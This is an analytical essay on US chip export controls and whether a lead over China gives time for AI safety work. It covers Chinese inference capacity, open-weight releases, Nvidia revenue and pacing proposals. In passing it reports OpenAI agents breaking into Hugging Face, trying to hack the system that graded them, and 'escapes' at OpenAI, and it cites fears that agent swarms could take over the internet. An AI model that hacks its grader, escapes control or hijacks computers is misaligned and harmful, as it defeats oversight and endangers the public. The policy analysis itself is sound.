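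On the other hand, inference can use weaker chips. To generate each token, a chip has to read the model's active parameters from memory, so fast memory often matters more than fast arithmetic. Nvidia's H20 calculates far more slowly than the H100 but reads its memory about 20 percent faster. A company can also divide its users among many small groups of chips that work separately, whereas a training run needs thousands of chips constantly exchanging data.

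When a lab publishes a model's weights, other people can run the model on their own chips. If an American company runs an open-weight Chinese model in Virginia, the Chinese lab needs no chips of its own to serve those users, but whoever runs the model still needs the hardware. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026), a mathematical model of open-weight releases, counts a user as having access to a demanding model such as Moonshot's K3 only once the user has both the weights and the means to run them. K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters. Even at 4 bits each, they take up 1,400 gigabytes, which would fill the memory of about ten H200 chips and leave no room for the users' text. Most firms that want to use K3 will have to rent it from a cloud company.

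### Serving users in China

Alibaba, which runs China's largest cloud business, has given the clearest forecast of a slowdown. On 19 November 2026, the day the remote access rule took effect, its chief executive, Eddie Wu, said the rule would affect the company's products and services the following year. He expected cloud revenue to grow by 30 to 45 percent, and said Alibaba might scale back its plan for more than 20 gigawatts of data centres by 2032, as Caixin reported. Cloud revenue had grown by 53 percent in the latest quarter, to 61 billion yuan, according to Asianet Newsable's *BABA Stock Edges Lower Premarket After Q2 Earnings*.

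If growth continued at 53 percent, quarterly revenue would be about 93 billion yuan a year later. At the forecast growth of 30 to 45 percent, it would be 79 to 88 billion, or 5 to 15 percent less. Alibaba would therefore expand more slowly but still serve far more customers than it does now.

Wu seems to think supply is limiting growth. According to HK01, he said 2027 and 2028 may be the two tightest years for computing power in China, and he expects growth above 50 percent to return in the second half of 2028, when Alibaba has more Chinese chips. Caixin says he lowered his forecast, but Yicai Global's *China's Alibaba to Use More Domestic Computing Power* (2026) says the target "remains" 30 to 45 percent. Wu also had disappointing news to explain, since adjusted earnings had missed analysts' estimates and the share price had fallen to a 22-month low the day before.

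The same results are evidence that earlier restrictions did not stop deployment. Alibaba's revenue from AI products more than doubled for the thirteenth quarter in a row, and customers in the car, finance and biotechnology industries expanded their use. This growth came after the first controls of October 2022. It might have been faster without them, but companies in China still got enough chips to adopt AI quickly. By mid-2026, generative AI had over 700 million users in China, according to an official estimate that Tao cites.

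Moonshot ran into a more visible shortage in July. Within days of releasing K3, it stopped selling new subscriptions because demand over 48 hours had nearly reached its capacity. Many users also found K3 noticeably slower than the best American models, according to The Korea Times' *Kimi K3 developer suspends new subscriptions amid compute constraints* (2026). Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, concluded that denying chips to Chinese labs weakens their ability to serve users around the world.

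Lian Jye Su, an analyst at the research firm Omdia, agreed that Moonshot lacked enough chips for the surge, but told AP (2026) that the main reason was probably that the company had not foreseen how popular K3 would be. OpenAI's experience supports his explanation. OpenAI can buy any chip Nvidia sells, yet by September it too had stopped accepting new subscribers to its most expensive ChatGPT plan. When a lab stops accepting new customers, it is short of compute, but American restrictions may not be the cause.

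Firms that build products on top of existing models report much less trouble. Jia Zijian, founder of the education technology company Inspired AI, told the news agency AFP, in a report carried by The Straits Times, that the effect on such firms had been minimal. He said very few of them train their own models, and those that do don't need the most powerful chips. But he was speaking less than two weeks after the rule took effect. His industry buys its computing power from companies like Alibaba, so a shortage there could later raise the prices it pays.

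Chinese chips could in principle handle most of the present demand for inference. ChinaTalk estimates that inference in China needs about 431,000 H100-equivalents, which is half the computing power Epoch AI expects from the chips Huawei makes this year. But if demand doubles every year, as Alibaba's AI revenue has, China will need about 1.7 million by 2028. Some of Huawei's chips also won't be available for inference, because the labs that lose the Nvidia chips they rent abroad will want them for training.

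### Pressure to keep releasing

A shortage of chips might also make some labs release models sooner. Small labs such as Moonshot and Zhipu aren't profitable and need new models to attract investors. Mint quotes Morningstar analyst Ivan Su as saying that for such labs "stalling out is an existential risk". A lab without enough chips to serve paying users depends even more on investors, so it may be tempted to release a model early or shorten its testing.

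The stock market shows how strong this pressure can be. When K3 came out, shares in Zhipu fell 28 percent on a Friday and another 20 percent the following Monday, a total loss of 42 percent in two trading days. MiniMax, another listed Chinese lab, lost about 25 percent. But the model that frightened investors came from a Chinese rival, and Chinese labs would compete with each other even without American restrictions.

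Delays at Zhipu and Moonshot suggest that the restrictions also slow the development of the models themselves. Labs might release small updates to older models in the meantime, but no lab is known to have released a model early because it lacked chips.

### Publishing weights when chips are scarce

Moonshot planned to publish K3's weights by 27 July, about a week after it stopped selling subscriptions. Companies with spare chips could then serve the customers Moonshot had to turn away. Moonshot can still earn something from partners such as the software firm Chinasoft, which agreed to build AI agents with Moonshot's models and share the revenue according to how many tokens customers use.

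If scarcity leads labs to publish their models, the restrictions help Chinese models spread at home and abroad. Scarcity would explain why labs give away something so expensive, but Moonshot had already scheduled K3's publication when it launched the model, before demand overwhelmed the company. Moonshot could have expected some shortage, though it said the demand had surprised it.

Labs also have other reasons to publish their models' weights. Open weights attract developers who improve a model and build tools for it, and the Chinese government encouraged open innovation in its "Internet Plus" strategy as early as 2015. Alibaba, which has far more computing power than Moonshot, released more than 100 open-weight models in its Qwen 2.5 family in 2024. Meta published its Llama models when it could buy as many Nvidia chips as it could afford. Labs therefore don't need to be short of chips to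 publish their weights, although a shortage might still encourage them to.

Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues (2026), in *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem*, looked for a connection between American policy and Chinese open-source AI. They combined Chinese policy documents, a database of open models, activity on the software platform GitHub, scientific papers, their authors' company affiliations, and US patents. The most relevant part of the study counts "forks" on GitHub, which are copies of projects that developers make in their own accounts, usually to use or change them.

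Jin and colleagues counted forks in the weeks around four American decisions: the CHIPS Act of August 2022, which subsidised American chipmaking, and the export controls of October 2022, October 2023 and December 2024. They compared activity after each decision with activity in the week before it. They also compared projects involving large language models with other projects, so that a general rise in Chinese programming wouldn't be mistaken for a response to chip policy.

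After the decisions, forks (copies) of language model projects rose by 0.143 per project per week in the Chinese data, or about one extra fork a week for every seven projects. The increase in the American data was 0.012, or about one for every 83 projects. The difference was largest around the decisions that directly restricted access to advanced chips.

The weakest part of the method is how it tells the countries apart. GitHub's activity records don't include a developer's location, so Jin and colleagues used the time of day, counting all activity up to and including hour 17 as Chinese and the rest as American. If the study used GitHub's Universal Time stamps unchanged, the "Chinese" hours run from 8 a.m. to almost 2 a.m. in Beijing, but they also include the European working day and the morning on the American east coast. The study would then have counted a surge of interest in Germany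 or India as Chinese.

Other events could also have affected the numbers. DeepSeek released V3 less than four weeks after the controls of December 2024, and a strong new Chinese model would have interested Chinese developers with or without the controls. Four decisions are too few to average out such coincidences.

Jin and colleagues also found that Chinese researchers, compared with American ones, wrote more papers about saving compute after the 2022 controls. But they counted the number of papers, and China was publishing more AI papers of every kind. The share of Chinese AI papers about saving compute would be a better measure.

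The study therefore doesn't show that restrictions caused the growth of open Chinese AI, and Jin and colleagues claim only an association. Fork counts also measure how many developers copy open software, while the scarcity theory is about why a lab publishes its weights. To test that theory, researchers could check whether the same lab publishes more when it is short of computing power.

There are a few signs of the second half of that pattern. When Alibaba announced in July that it would publish the weights of Qwen 3.8, The Decoder's *Moonshot pauses new Kimi K3 subscriptions after GPU demand maxes out* called it the first open Qwen model "in a while". Anthropic had also said that Chinese labs seemed to be keeping their best models to themselves. A company with a large cloud business has reason to keep its models closed, since it can sell access to them on its own chips. But Alibaba still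 decided to publish a model that it ranked second only to Anthropic's Fable 5, so there is no settled trend towards closed models.

### Where the chips go instead

American companies could deploy more AI if they got the chips that export restrictions keep from China. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) describes shortages of AI processors and the memory they use. Packaging, the step that joins memory and processor, is scarce too. When these shortages limit how many chips Nvidia can make, every chip for China leaves less supply for other customers.

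Memory gives a rough estimate of how many newer chips Nvidia could make in place of H200s for China. An H200 has 141 gigabytes and a newer B300 has 288, so the memory for two H200s is almost enough for one B300, which does 8-bit calculations about 14 percent faster than the two together. Washington approved the shipment of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China. If all of them were H200s and Nvidia used their memory for B300s instead, it could make about 440,000, or 6 percent of the 6.9 million B300-equivalents that the Institute for Progress expects the United States to produce in 2026.

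Even 6 percent is probably too high. The memory in the two chips isn't identical, and many of the H200s have already been made and are in Hong Kong. Beijing has also kept most of the H200s out of China, so if any parts were freed, its barriers are a major reason.

A sudden ban frees even fewer parts. When the US government restricted the H20 in April 2025, Nvidia was left with chips and orders for parts that it couldn't easily use elsewhere, because it had designed the H20 for China. It wrote off $4.5 billion, less than the $5.5 billion it had expected, because it was able to reuse some of the materials.

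The November rule could also free finished chips, though this too would add little to the American supply. Oracle can offer other customers the 100,000 chips it had reportedly meant to lease to Tencent, and operators in Malaysia can look for American customers. According to a tracker cited by EconoTimes, about 70 percent of the world's AI computing power is in the United States and 10 percent is in China. If Chinese companies rent a fifth of their total computing power abroad, as ChinaTalk estimates, the rented chips equal less than 4 percent of American computing power.

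OpenAI and other companies with waiting customers could use more chips immediately, although they might use some for training. Others would first need more data centre space with power. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said in late 2025 that his problwas a lack of such space, and that he could end up with chips in storage. The redirection of chips has probably helped American deployment, but only slightly.

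### What Nvidia loses

In the quarter when the ban began, Nvidia had $44 billion in revenue and says it could not ship another $2.5 billion worth of H20 chips. It expected to lose $8 billion in sales the next quarter. Critics of the restrictions worry that lost sales mean less money for research, and so weaker chips for American companies later.

In the financial year that ended in January 2025, Nvidia spent $12.9 billion on research and development, almost 10 percent of its revenue. At that rate, the $10.5 billion in lost sales would have paid for about $1 billion of research. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, has estimated that the whole Chinese market is worth $50 billion a year to the company, which would pay for about $5 billion of research at the same rate. But he has an interest in a high figure, and his estimate assumes that Beijing would let Chinese companies buy freely.

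The calculation also assumes that Nvidia cuts research in proportion to its sales. A very profitable company doesn't have to, and Nvidia's research spending had risen by nearly half in the year before the ban. Its recent earnings make a shortage of research money unlikely for now. Any damage would appear years later, with some chips designed more slowly or not at all.

Whether critics or supporters are closer to right about a blocked chip sale depends on whether Nvidia can sell the chip to an American customer instead. If it can, American deployment gains and Nvidia loses little revenue. If nobody else wants the chip, as happened with much of the H20 stock, Nvidia loses the revenue and American deployment gains nothing. The first case should be more common while chips are scarce. If the shortage ends, lost Chinese sales will cost Nvidia more.

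An export restriction on models, rather than chips, has directly slowed American deployment, and for a time it did more than any chip rule to stop Americans using American AI. In June 2026, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to obtain licences before giving any foreign person, including those living in the United States, access to its two most advanced models. Officials were reportedly worried about the models' ability to carry out cyberattacks. Anthropic could not quickly separate foreign users from the rest, so it switched the models off for everyone, according to Woodward and Rogoyski.

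### Data centres in third countries

The restrictions on China first brought business to its neighbours. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the world's largest importers of AI chips because data centres there could serve Chinese customers, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). The November rule threatens that business, and it also requires licences for advanced chips going to these four countries and Brazil, even if no Chinese customer will use them.

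A Malaysian company that wants to run AI for local hospitals may now have to wait for a licence. Shipments already on their way got only 30 days' grace. Data centres with Chinese tenants face a bigger problem because they may have to interrupt services or lose customers. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) warns that existing contracts may not entitle operators to the customer information the rule requires. DayOne, a Johor operator, is especially exposed because it depends on one customer for most of its revenue.

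Wei Sun, an analyst at Counterpoint Research, said data centre projects in Southeast Asia faced doubts about their funding and their ability to attract customers, according to EconoTimes. Operators who lose Chinese tenants may rent chips to local users more cheaply for a while. But Chinese tenants also paid for many of these data centres, and without them investors will probably build fewer.

American cloud companies are best placed to take over because they are exempt from the licence requirement for the five countries, while the region's own operators have to apply. This advantage may not last, because Trump has also talked about restricting the data centres that American companies run abroad.

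Chinese chipmakers are unlikely to fill the gap soon. In May 2025, a Malaysian deputy minister announced a plan to use 3,000 of Huawei's Ascend chips, but her office soon withdrew the statement. The plan was also far smaller than Oracle's proposed lease of 100,000 chips to Tencent. Huawei can't make enough chips for its customers at home, and it can export more only if Chinese production grows faster than Chinese demand.

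The Commerce Secretary can add more countries to the five under this requirement (A&O Shearman, *BIS Interim Final Rule*, 2026). The rule could also change, since BIS is accepting comments until 19 January 2027 (National Law Review, *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing*, 2026).

Chinese models may reach these countries more easily than Chinese chips. Woodward and Rogoyski argue that the June 2026 order showed allied governments how quickly they could lose access to American AI. They advise smaller countries to run models on hardware they control and to keep open-weight models as a backup, though they warn that this backup is more exposed to politics than people assume. Many of the best open-weight models are Chinese, so this advice gives governments a reason to adopt them, but no figures yet show that the order led any to do so.

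### The effects compared

| Effect | Direction | Strength of evidence | Time scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese companies have fewer chips to serve users | Slows deployment in China | Moderate: Alibaba's forecast and Moonshot's pause, both with other possible causes | Mostly 2027 and 2028 |
| Older and Chinese chips handle inference | Softens that slowdown | Moderate: rapid growth under earlier controls | Already under way |
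| Small labs release models to raise money | Could hasten deployment in China | Weak: the pressure is real, but the known releases came later, not earlier | Months |
| Labs short of chips publish their weights | Could hasten the spread of Chinese models everywhere | Weak: an association, with several other explanations | Days to months after a release |
| Parts and chips go to American buyers | Hastens American deployment slightly | Weak: a rough calculation of a few percent | Months |
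| Nvidia has less revenue for research | Could slow American deployment | Weak: real losses, but no sign of less research | Several years |
| Licences and lost Chinese tenants in the five countries | Probably slows deployment there | Moderate for the burden on operators, weak for local users | From November 2026 |
| American cloud companies replace local operators there | Softens that slowdown | Weak: inferred from the exemption | One to several years |

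## Does a larger lead give more time for safety work?

Supporters of tighter chip controls often argue that the controls help with safety, because American developers can slow down and make their models safe if Chinese labs are far enough behind. Anthropic's Dario Amodei has developed this argument furthest. He gave an early version in an interview with ChinaTalk, saying that if America were two years ahead, it might spend six months of that time on safety. He admitted that the plan might be futile.

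### What Anthropic wants the lead for

In a May 2026 paper, Anthropic described two scenarios for 2028. In the first, Washington stops smuggling, offshore renting and distillation, and American models are 12 to 24 months ahead. When an American lab releases a much stronger model in 2028, Chinese labs have nothing similar until 2029 or 2030. In the second, Washington leaves these routes open or loosens its rules, and Chinese models are only a few months behind. Anthropic fears that governments in a race this close would hesitate to pass safety rules.

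Anthropic wants democracies to use the lead to shape the rules for AI, fix weaknesses in their computer networks and bargain with Beijing from a strong position. The paper does not propose that American labs slow down, and in the favourable scenario their lead is still growing in 2028.

A head start can help with security. In April 2026, Anthropic gave selected partners early access to Mythos Preview, a model that can find software vulnerabilities by itself. Anthropic reports that Mozilla fixed more security bugs in its Firefox browser that month than in all of 2025. The head start ends when a rival releases a similar model, so it helps more if every rival is far behind.

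In September, Amodei went further and called for AI capabilities themselves to grow more slowly. His reasons were that AI had begun to speed up its own development that summer and that OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. He worried that within 6 to 12 months, a similar swarm of agents could take over the entire internet through a network of hijacked computers.

Amodei saw little point in the pause that campaigners proposed in 2023, because nobody could say what to do with the extra time. Models at the time were too weak to deceive people or act coherently on their own. He wrote that studying their dangers would have been like experimenting on bacteria to learn about human psychology. Today's models misbehave in ways that researchers can study, and he believes that even an extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk.

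In passages that Qian quotes, Amodei warns that if American companies slow down by more than their lead, Chinese projects will pull ahead. He therefore wants democracies to make the lead as large as possible. *AI slow down* (Kumari, 2026) lists the measures he proposes: restricting sales of chips and chipmaking machines, stopping smuggling and remote access, and protecting model weights from theft. He believes these measures could widen the lead over the next three to five years.

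Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) proposed five elements for a law: risk assessments, testing and audits, outside evaluators inside the companies, a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, and pacing. Pacing would block models above certain capability thresholds unless safety had also improved, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. Amodei still rejects a complete pause, partly because an authoritarian state might then build powerful AI first.

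### How long a lead lasts

Suppose that an American leader is 6 months ahead of a Chinese follower, measured in progress at normal speed. If the leader slows to half speed and the follower continues at full speed, the follower gains half a month every month and catches up after 12 months. In those 12 months the leader makes 6 months of normal progress, so its lead has allowed a delay of 6 months.

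If export restrictions hold the follower to three-quarters speed, it catches up by only a quarter of a month every month. The same lead then lasts 24 months and allows 12 months of delay. If the leader doesn't slow down, its lead grows, but dangerous capabilities arrive as early as they would have without the restrictions.

More generally, let L be the lead, u the leader's speed and v the follower's speed, where normal speed is 1. If the leader is slower than the follower, the lead lasts L / (v − u) months, and

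delay = L × (1 − u) / (v − u).

| Leader's speed | Follower's speed | How long a 6-month lead lasts | Delay gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stopped | Full | 6 months | 6 months |
| Half | Full | 12 months | 6 months |
| Stopped | Three quarters | 8 months | 8 months |
| Half | Three quarters | 24 months | 12 months |
| Three quarters | Three quarters | Indefinitely | 3 months every year |
| Full | Three quarters | Grows by 3 months every year | None |

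If the follower moves at full speed, the leader can delay its own progress by the length of its lead before the follower catches up, whether it stops or only slows down. A mild slowdown eventually gains more delay than a full stop if the follower is slower, because the follower then takes much longer to catch up.

With the average gap of seven months reported by Epoch AI, the leader could delay its progress by seven months before a follower at full speed caught up. That is well short of the year or two that Amodei wants. If restrictions held the follower to three-quarters speed and the leader went at half speed, the same lead would allow 14 months of delay.

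Strict enforcement could plausibly slow China's progress to about three-quarters of its normal speed. ChinaTalk estimated that cutting off half of China's rented compute would delay its frontier compute by five or six months by the end of 2028. A delay of that length over about two years means that compute advances at roughly 77 percent of its normal speed, though Chinese models may be delayed less.

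For Anthropic's forecast to come true, the effects would have to be similar or much larger. A seven-month lead would grow to 12 months in two years if China progressed at about 79 percent of the American speed, and to 24 months if it progressed at 29 percent. The lower end of the forecast therefore looks attainable, but the upper end would require Chinese progress to slow dramatically or American progress to accelerate.

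A lead also takes time to build. If the follower moves at three-quarters of the leader's speed, the leader needs two years at full speed to extend its lead from 6 to 12 months. Amodei worries about what agents could do within a year, and new restrictions can't add much to the lead that soon. Until then, they would help mainly by making the existing lead last longer once American labs slow down.

### Followers that copy

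These calculations assume that the follower's speed doesn't depend on the leader's. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* compares Chinese labs to a cyclist who saves energy by riding close behind another. Chinese labs distil American models, buy training data a few months after American labs do, when it is cheaper, and adopt methods that American labs have already shown to work. If American labs slow down, Chinese labs have less to copy.

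ChinaTalk estimates that China is six or seven months behind the United States, and would be 13 or 14 months behind if it didn't copy American models through distillation. This is based on an estimate by the Institute for Progress that the top American labs have about 16 times as much compute as the Chinese labs. By past trends, that should put the American labs about 13 months ahead, but the institute thinks distillation lets the Chinese labs make up about half of that gap. ChinaTalk's estimate is rough because there is little evidence on the effect of distillation.

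Suppose half of a Chinese lab's progress comes from its own work and half from copying the American leader, and the copying slows in proportion to the leader's progress. If the leader drops to half speed, the Chinese lab drops to three-quarters speed, even without new restrictions. A 6-month lead then lasts 24 months, as in the earlier example. In practice, the Chinese lab would probably slow later, since it could first use American advances it had not yet copied.

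Copying also complicates the case for blocking distillation. Anthropic says early evidence suggests that its new defences have cut the data distillers collect by 90 to 99 percent, though it expects attackers to find ways around them. If the defences hold, the American lead should grow, but Chinese labs would depend less on American progress and so would slow down less when American labs did.

American labs could also keep developing at full speed but test finished models for longer before releasing them. If they delayed each release by six months, Chinese labs would have to wait six months longer for new models to learn from, so the gap might hardly change. Users would be safer, but the delay would do little to reduce dangers inside the labs, such as the escapes at OpenAI. ChinaTalk does not count delaying releases as pacing, because capabilities would keep growing.

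Limiting a leader's compute would set it back less than one might expect, because each step in capability takes several times more compute than the last. If training compute grows fivefold every year, a lab that gives up half of its compute falls back by 12 × log(2) / log(5), or about five months. It then progresses at its old rate, so a lasting slowdown would require limiting how fast its compute grows. ChinaTalk concludes that restrictions on American labs would use up part of their lead over China but probably not all of it.

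### When AI speeds up its own development

Recursive self-improvement could change how fast each side advances during the race, and Anthropic expects it to turn an advantage in compute into a lasting lead. In an early sign of this acceleration, METR, an independent evaluation group, estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, largely because of help from AI, WPXI reports.

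Suppose AI has just doubled the leader's speed, while a follower 6 months behind continues at the old speed. The leader can now return to its old speed without losing any of its lead. But after 6 months, the follower reaches the level at which AI doubles its speed too. If the leader is still holding back, the follower catches up in another 6 months, a year after the leader slowed down.

Amodei's proposed speed limit would make every frontier lab wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to help build the next one, which would give people time to study each model first. A qualified agency could extend the wait, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). Amodei compares the rule to a control rod, which keeps a nuclear reactor's chain reaction under control.

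The effect depends on how long a lab takes to build each model. The next table shows a lab's speed compared with its speed without the rule, if all work on the next model stops during the wait:

| Time to build the next model | 14-day wait | 60-day wait | 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 96% | 86% | 80% |
| 6 months | 93% | 75% | 67% |
| 2 months | 81% | 50% | 40% |

The rule slows a lab more the faster the lab builds new models, so it would have its strongest effect on runaway self-improvement. The real slowdown would be smaller than in the table, because researchers could keep working with older models during the wait. If only American labs observed a 90-day wait and took six months to build each model, they would progress at about two-thirds of full speed or faster. A 6-month lead over a follower at full speed would then last at least 18 months.

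### What Anthropic has given up so far

Anthropic has delayed the initial training of its next frontier model by at least six weeks, from November 2026 to January 2027. Amodei says the company will use the time to better protect the model's weights and improve its alignment, and will wait longer if it isn't satisfied by January. Anthropic has also paused the general release of new frontier models until it is better at detecting misuse.

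Anthropic has also adopted a short version of the waiting period. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it may use the model for safety work but not for research on making future models more capable.

Amodei calls the six-week delay very substantial, because American labs are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. Six weeks is about a fifth of a seven-month lead over China, and nearly half of a three-month lead over an American rival. But the delay is small compared with the recent acceleration. A company that has doubled its speed of development but loses six weeks in a year still progresses about 1.8 times as fast as it did a year ago.

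Outsiders can't check the delay directly. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post, points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original training date or will see the new one. But the company had mentioned a delay of more than a month in the prospectus for its share offering in October, before the essay came out. A false statement in a prospectus could bring legal trouble, so even the blogger believes that Anthropic postponed something.

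Anthropic has not visibly lost sales or investors because of the delay. It launched Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after Amodei's September essay and two more models ten days before its shares began trading. On the day he announced the delay, the shares rose almost 16 percent. Tech Trenches notes that funds had to buy them that day because the company was joining a major stock index, so the rise is weak evidence of how investors judged the delay.

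Anthropic may have made a larger sacrifice earlier in 2026. Amodei said in October that the company had held Mythos back from February to June and had probably given up a significant part of a several-month lead. American rivals would have benefited most, since they were closest behind.

### Rivals at home

American developers can't use their whole lead over China for safety work unless they all slow down. Suppose Anthropic is two months ahead of OpenAI and seven months ahead of the best Chinese lab. If Anthropic alone drops to half speed, OpenAI catches up after four months, and Anthropic has delayed the frontier by two months. From then on, OpenAI advances the frontier at full speed. America is still five months ahead of China, but Anthropic can't use that time by itself.

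When Anthropic dropped its unconditional pledge to pause, its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, argued that stopping while competitors continued "wouldn't actually help anyone" (Fortune, 2026). Google doesn't appear to be slowing down. It released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, by Freedom Bunker's count.

Export restrictions do not help with this problem, as the model of Armstrong and colleagues also implies. Amodei proposes that democratic governments and companies set common standards and limits on speed, though he concedes that some forms of coordination are legally difficult without government support. A mandatory waiting period would bind OpenAI and Google as well as Anthropic, so no American lab would lose ground to another by complying.

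Amodei also expects voluntary steps to spread. When recruits choose Anthropic because of a particular safety practice, he tells them to say so to the companies they turned down, and he says those companies then take more interest in the practice. OpenAI matched Anthropic's promise to admit outside evaluators, but that doesn't show that rivals would also copy a delay, because admitting evaluators reduces a company's lead much less than delaying a model does.

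### Would anyone spend the lead?

Even if American labs could coordinate, they might use a larger lead to go faster. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a slower follower can make pausing less attractive to the leader, which is one reason to expect this. In Anthropic's favourable scenario for 2028, the lead is still growing, so American labs are not giving up any of it at that point. Trump, who would have to sign any law, opposes a slowdown because he wants to protect the lead.

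Qian asked people in Washington how far ahead America would have to be before it could slow down. Several had told her that tighter controls would make slowing down more comfortable, but none could give her a number. She thinks the fear of China is largely psychological and will persist however large the measured lead is, because people can always point to another Chinese strength. Many cite electricity, for example, since China generates about twice as much as the United States. But China can't turn the extra power into much computing without more advanced chips.

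A government could meet this objection by stating in advance how large a lead it needs and what limits would take effect once independent testers had measured that lead. It would also have to specify what the testers should measure. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) criticizes Amodei for asserting that a lead is important without showing which capabilities matter or how a small advantage in models becomes military dominance. He also asks why we should expect the United States to control an AI powerful enough to make every other source of national strength irrelevant.

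Others doubt that Anthropic wants to slow down. In June 2026, the company suggested an international mechanism for slowing or pausing AI if the leading labs took part and could prove they had slowed. Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician at Bentley University, told Scientific American that he didn't consider this a genuine call to slow down and thought Amodei wanted to continue at full speed. The six-week delay in November is some evidence against his view because it didn't depend on what rivals did, but it was too short to refute him.

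### Does America already have enough of a lead?

Some critics want America to slow down more and think it already can. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* argues that America has about ten times as much compute as China and that its advantage is growing. If so, safety measures would use up only a small part of the lead. For example, OpenAI's monitoring added 20 percent to its computing costs. If OpenAI took all of that compute from training, it would fall back by 12 × log(1.2) / log(5) months, or about six weeks.

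mtslive, in *America First*, asks whether America could slow down alone, on the grounds that no other country can produce a frontier model. thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, similarly thinks that America's lead is larger than Amodei says, especially if the question is whether China could push the frontier much further itself. ChinaTalk's estimates give this view some support. A Chinese lab that relied only on its own work would be 13 or 14 months behind, so it might need that long to overtake an American lab that stopped. It would need less time if it could build on what it had already copied.

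thezvi is dissatisfied with much of the plan, though he supports the chip bills that Amodei wants Congress to pass. He doubts that risk reports and audits would stop a company that met the rules on paper while ignoring their purpose. Outside evaluators have not received all the access that the labs promised, he writes, partly because the labs want to protect their trade secrets. He also wants Amodei to say whether he would support an indefinite pause if every relevant party joined it, and to explain why he believes that Anthropic can build powerful AI safely.

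Other critics want no slowdown. Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, agrees with Trump that whoever wins AI wins. If the first country to reach some level of AI gained permanent dominance, America would have good reason to keep every month of its lead. But a country that lost control of its AI just before reaching that level would not win, so even someone who shares Trump's view has reason to use part of the lead for safety work. The remaining disagreement is about how large the danger is and how much the extra months would reduce it.

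### Short leads and stolen models

*Mutually Assured Deregulation* argues that a country should not give up safety rules for a lead in AI, because AI is software and spreads quickly. The lead would disappear within months, and the country would no longer have its safeguards.

The evidence for such short leads is a narrowing performance gap, but the figures match Stanford's preference ratings, which do not show large differences on difficult work. On Epoch AI's index, American leads have been short but have not vanished. The essay's argument is strongest against people who want to stay ahead by dropping safety rules. Amodei instead wants to stay ahead by restricting China, then use the lead to make stricter rules feasible.

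Theft is a more serious threat to his plan. If a Chinese lab stole the weights of the best American model, it would immediately have the same abilities, however long the American lead had been. A longer lead also makes theft more attractive, because the thief saves more time. If American labs slowed down and then had their weights stolen, China could catch up during the slowdown.

If a model's weights were stolen, the United States would still keep some of its advantage. The thief would need chips to run the model for many users and to train its successor, so export restrictions would limit what it could do. Slowing down can also help prevent a theft. Anthropic is using its six-week delay partly to protect the new model's weights before training begins, giving up some of its lead to make the rest more secure.

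### Who would benefit from the rules?

Amodei's proposals would also suit Anthropic commercially. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but objects to giving Amodei so much influence over the pace. Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to go public when Amodei called for a slowdown. If every lab slows down equally, the leading lab keeps its lead. *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that Xiao Qian, a researcher at Tsinghua University, made a similar point about China, noting that Anthropic competes with Chinese open models.

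Brivael Le Pogam, a co-founder of the AI video company Argil, expects the established labs to shut out newcomers by writing rules that only companies with large legal teams can follow. He also thinks Amodei has overlooked the risk that regulators might misuse their power to stop a model.

Anthropic's interest is a good reason to examine the details of a law, but it doesn't show that slowing down would fail. Some of what Amodei asks for would inconvenience Anthropic. He opposes a federal law that would stop states from passing stricter rules, and he wants AI companies to remain liable for harm even when they have followed the law. He also says nobody should rely on large technology companies to regulate themselves.

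The answer to Le Pogam depends on the threshold. A rule for models that advance the frontier would not affect most start-ups, since very few companies can afford to train such a model. It could still hold back a newcomer about to reach the frontier, and a regulator with the power to extend a 90-day wait could abuse that power. Fixed criteria and a right of appeal would reduce both risks, though appeals might weaken the rule.

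### Can safety researchers use the time?

The value of a delay also depends on what safety researchers can learn from the models they have. Amodei rejected a pause in 2023 because models were too weak to study, and in 2029 someone could say the same of today's models. If researchers can learn about the most dangerous behaviour only from models that show it, slowing down now gives them extra time with models that don't. It may also use up some of the American labs' lead, which researchers will need later.

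Amodei replies that current models already provide an almost endless supply of things to study. In the Hugging Face attack, for example, OpenAI's agents tried to hack the system that graded them. Researchers can now test whether better training prevents such behaviour. Some of their results may not apply to stronger models, but developers that wait for those models will have less time to act on what they find.

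The waiting period partly avoids the problem because it begins after a lab has trained its new model. Safety researchers can work with the most capable model available while the lab keeps it out of capability research. But the company decides what counts as safety work, as Tech Trenches observes of Anthropic's 14-day version. For instance, a method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably can make it both safer and more useful.

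Even a short delay can be useful for safety work when the models are strong enough. During OpenAI's September pause, its models found flaws in the company's defences that the models of 2023 could not have found.

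## Do the restrictions make an agreement to slow down more likely or less?

American labs can slow down alone only for as long as their lead over China lasts. If both countries agreed to slow down, and each could check on the other, safety researchers could have far more time. Export restrictions might make China more or less willing to agree, depending partly on why the two countries are racing.

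### Two readings of the contest

In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing, whatever the other does, even though both would be better off if neither raced. Neither can rely on the other's promise to slow down unless someone can punish cheating. In a trust dilemma, each side would rather hold back if it were sure the other would too, and races only because it isn't sure, so reassurance may be enough to get both to hold back.

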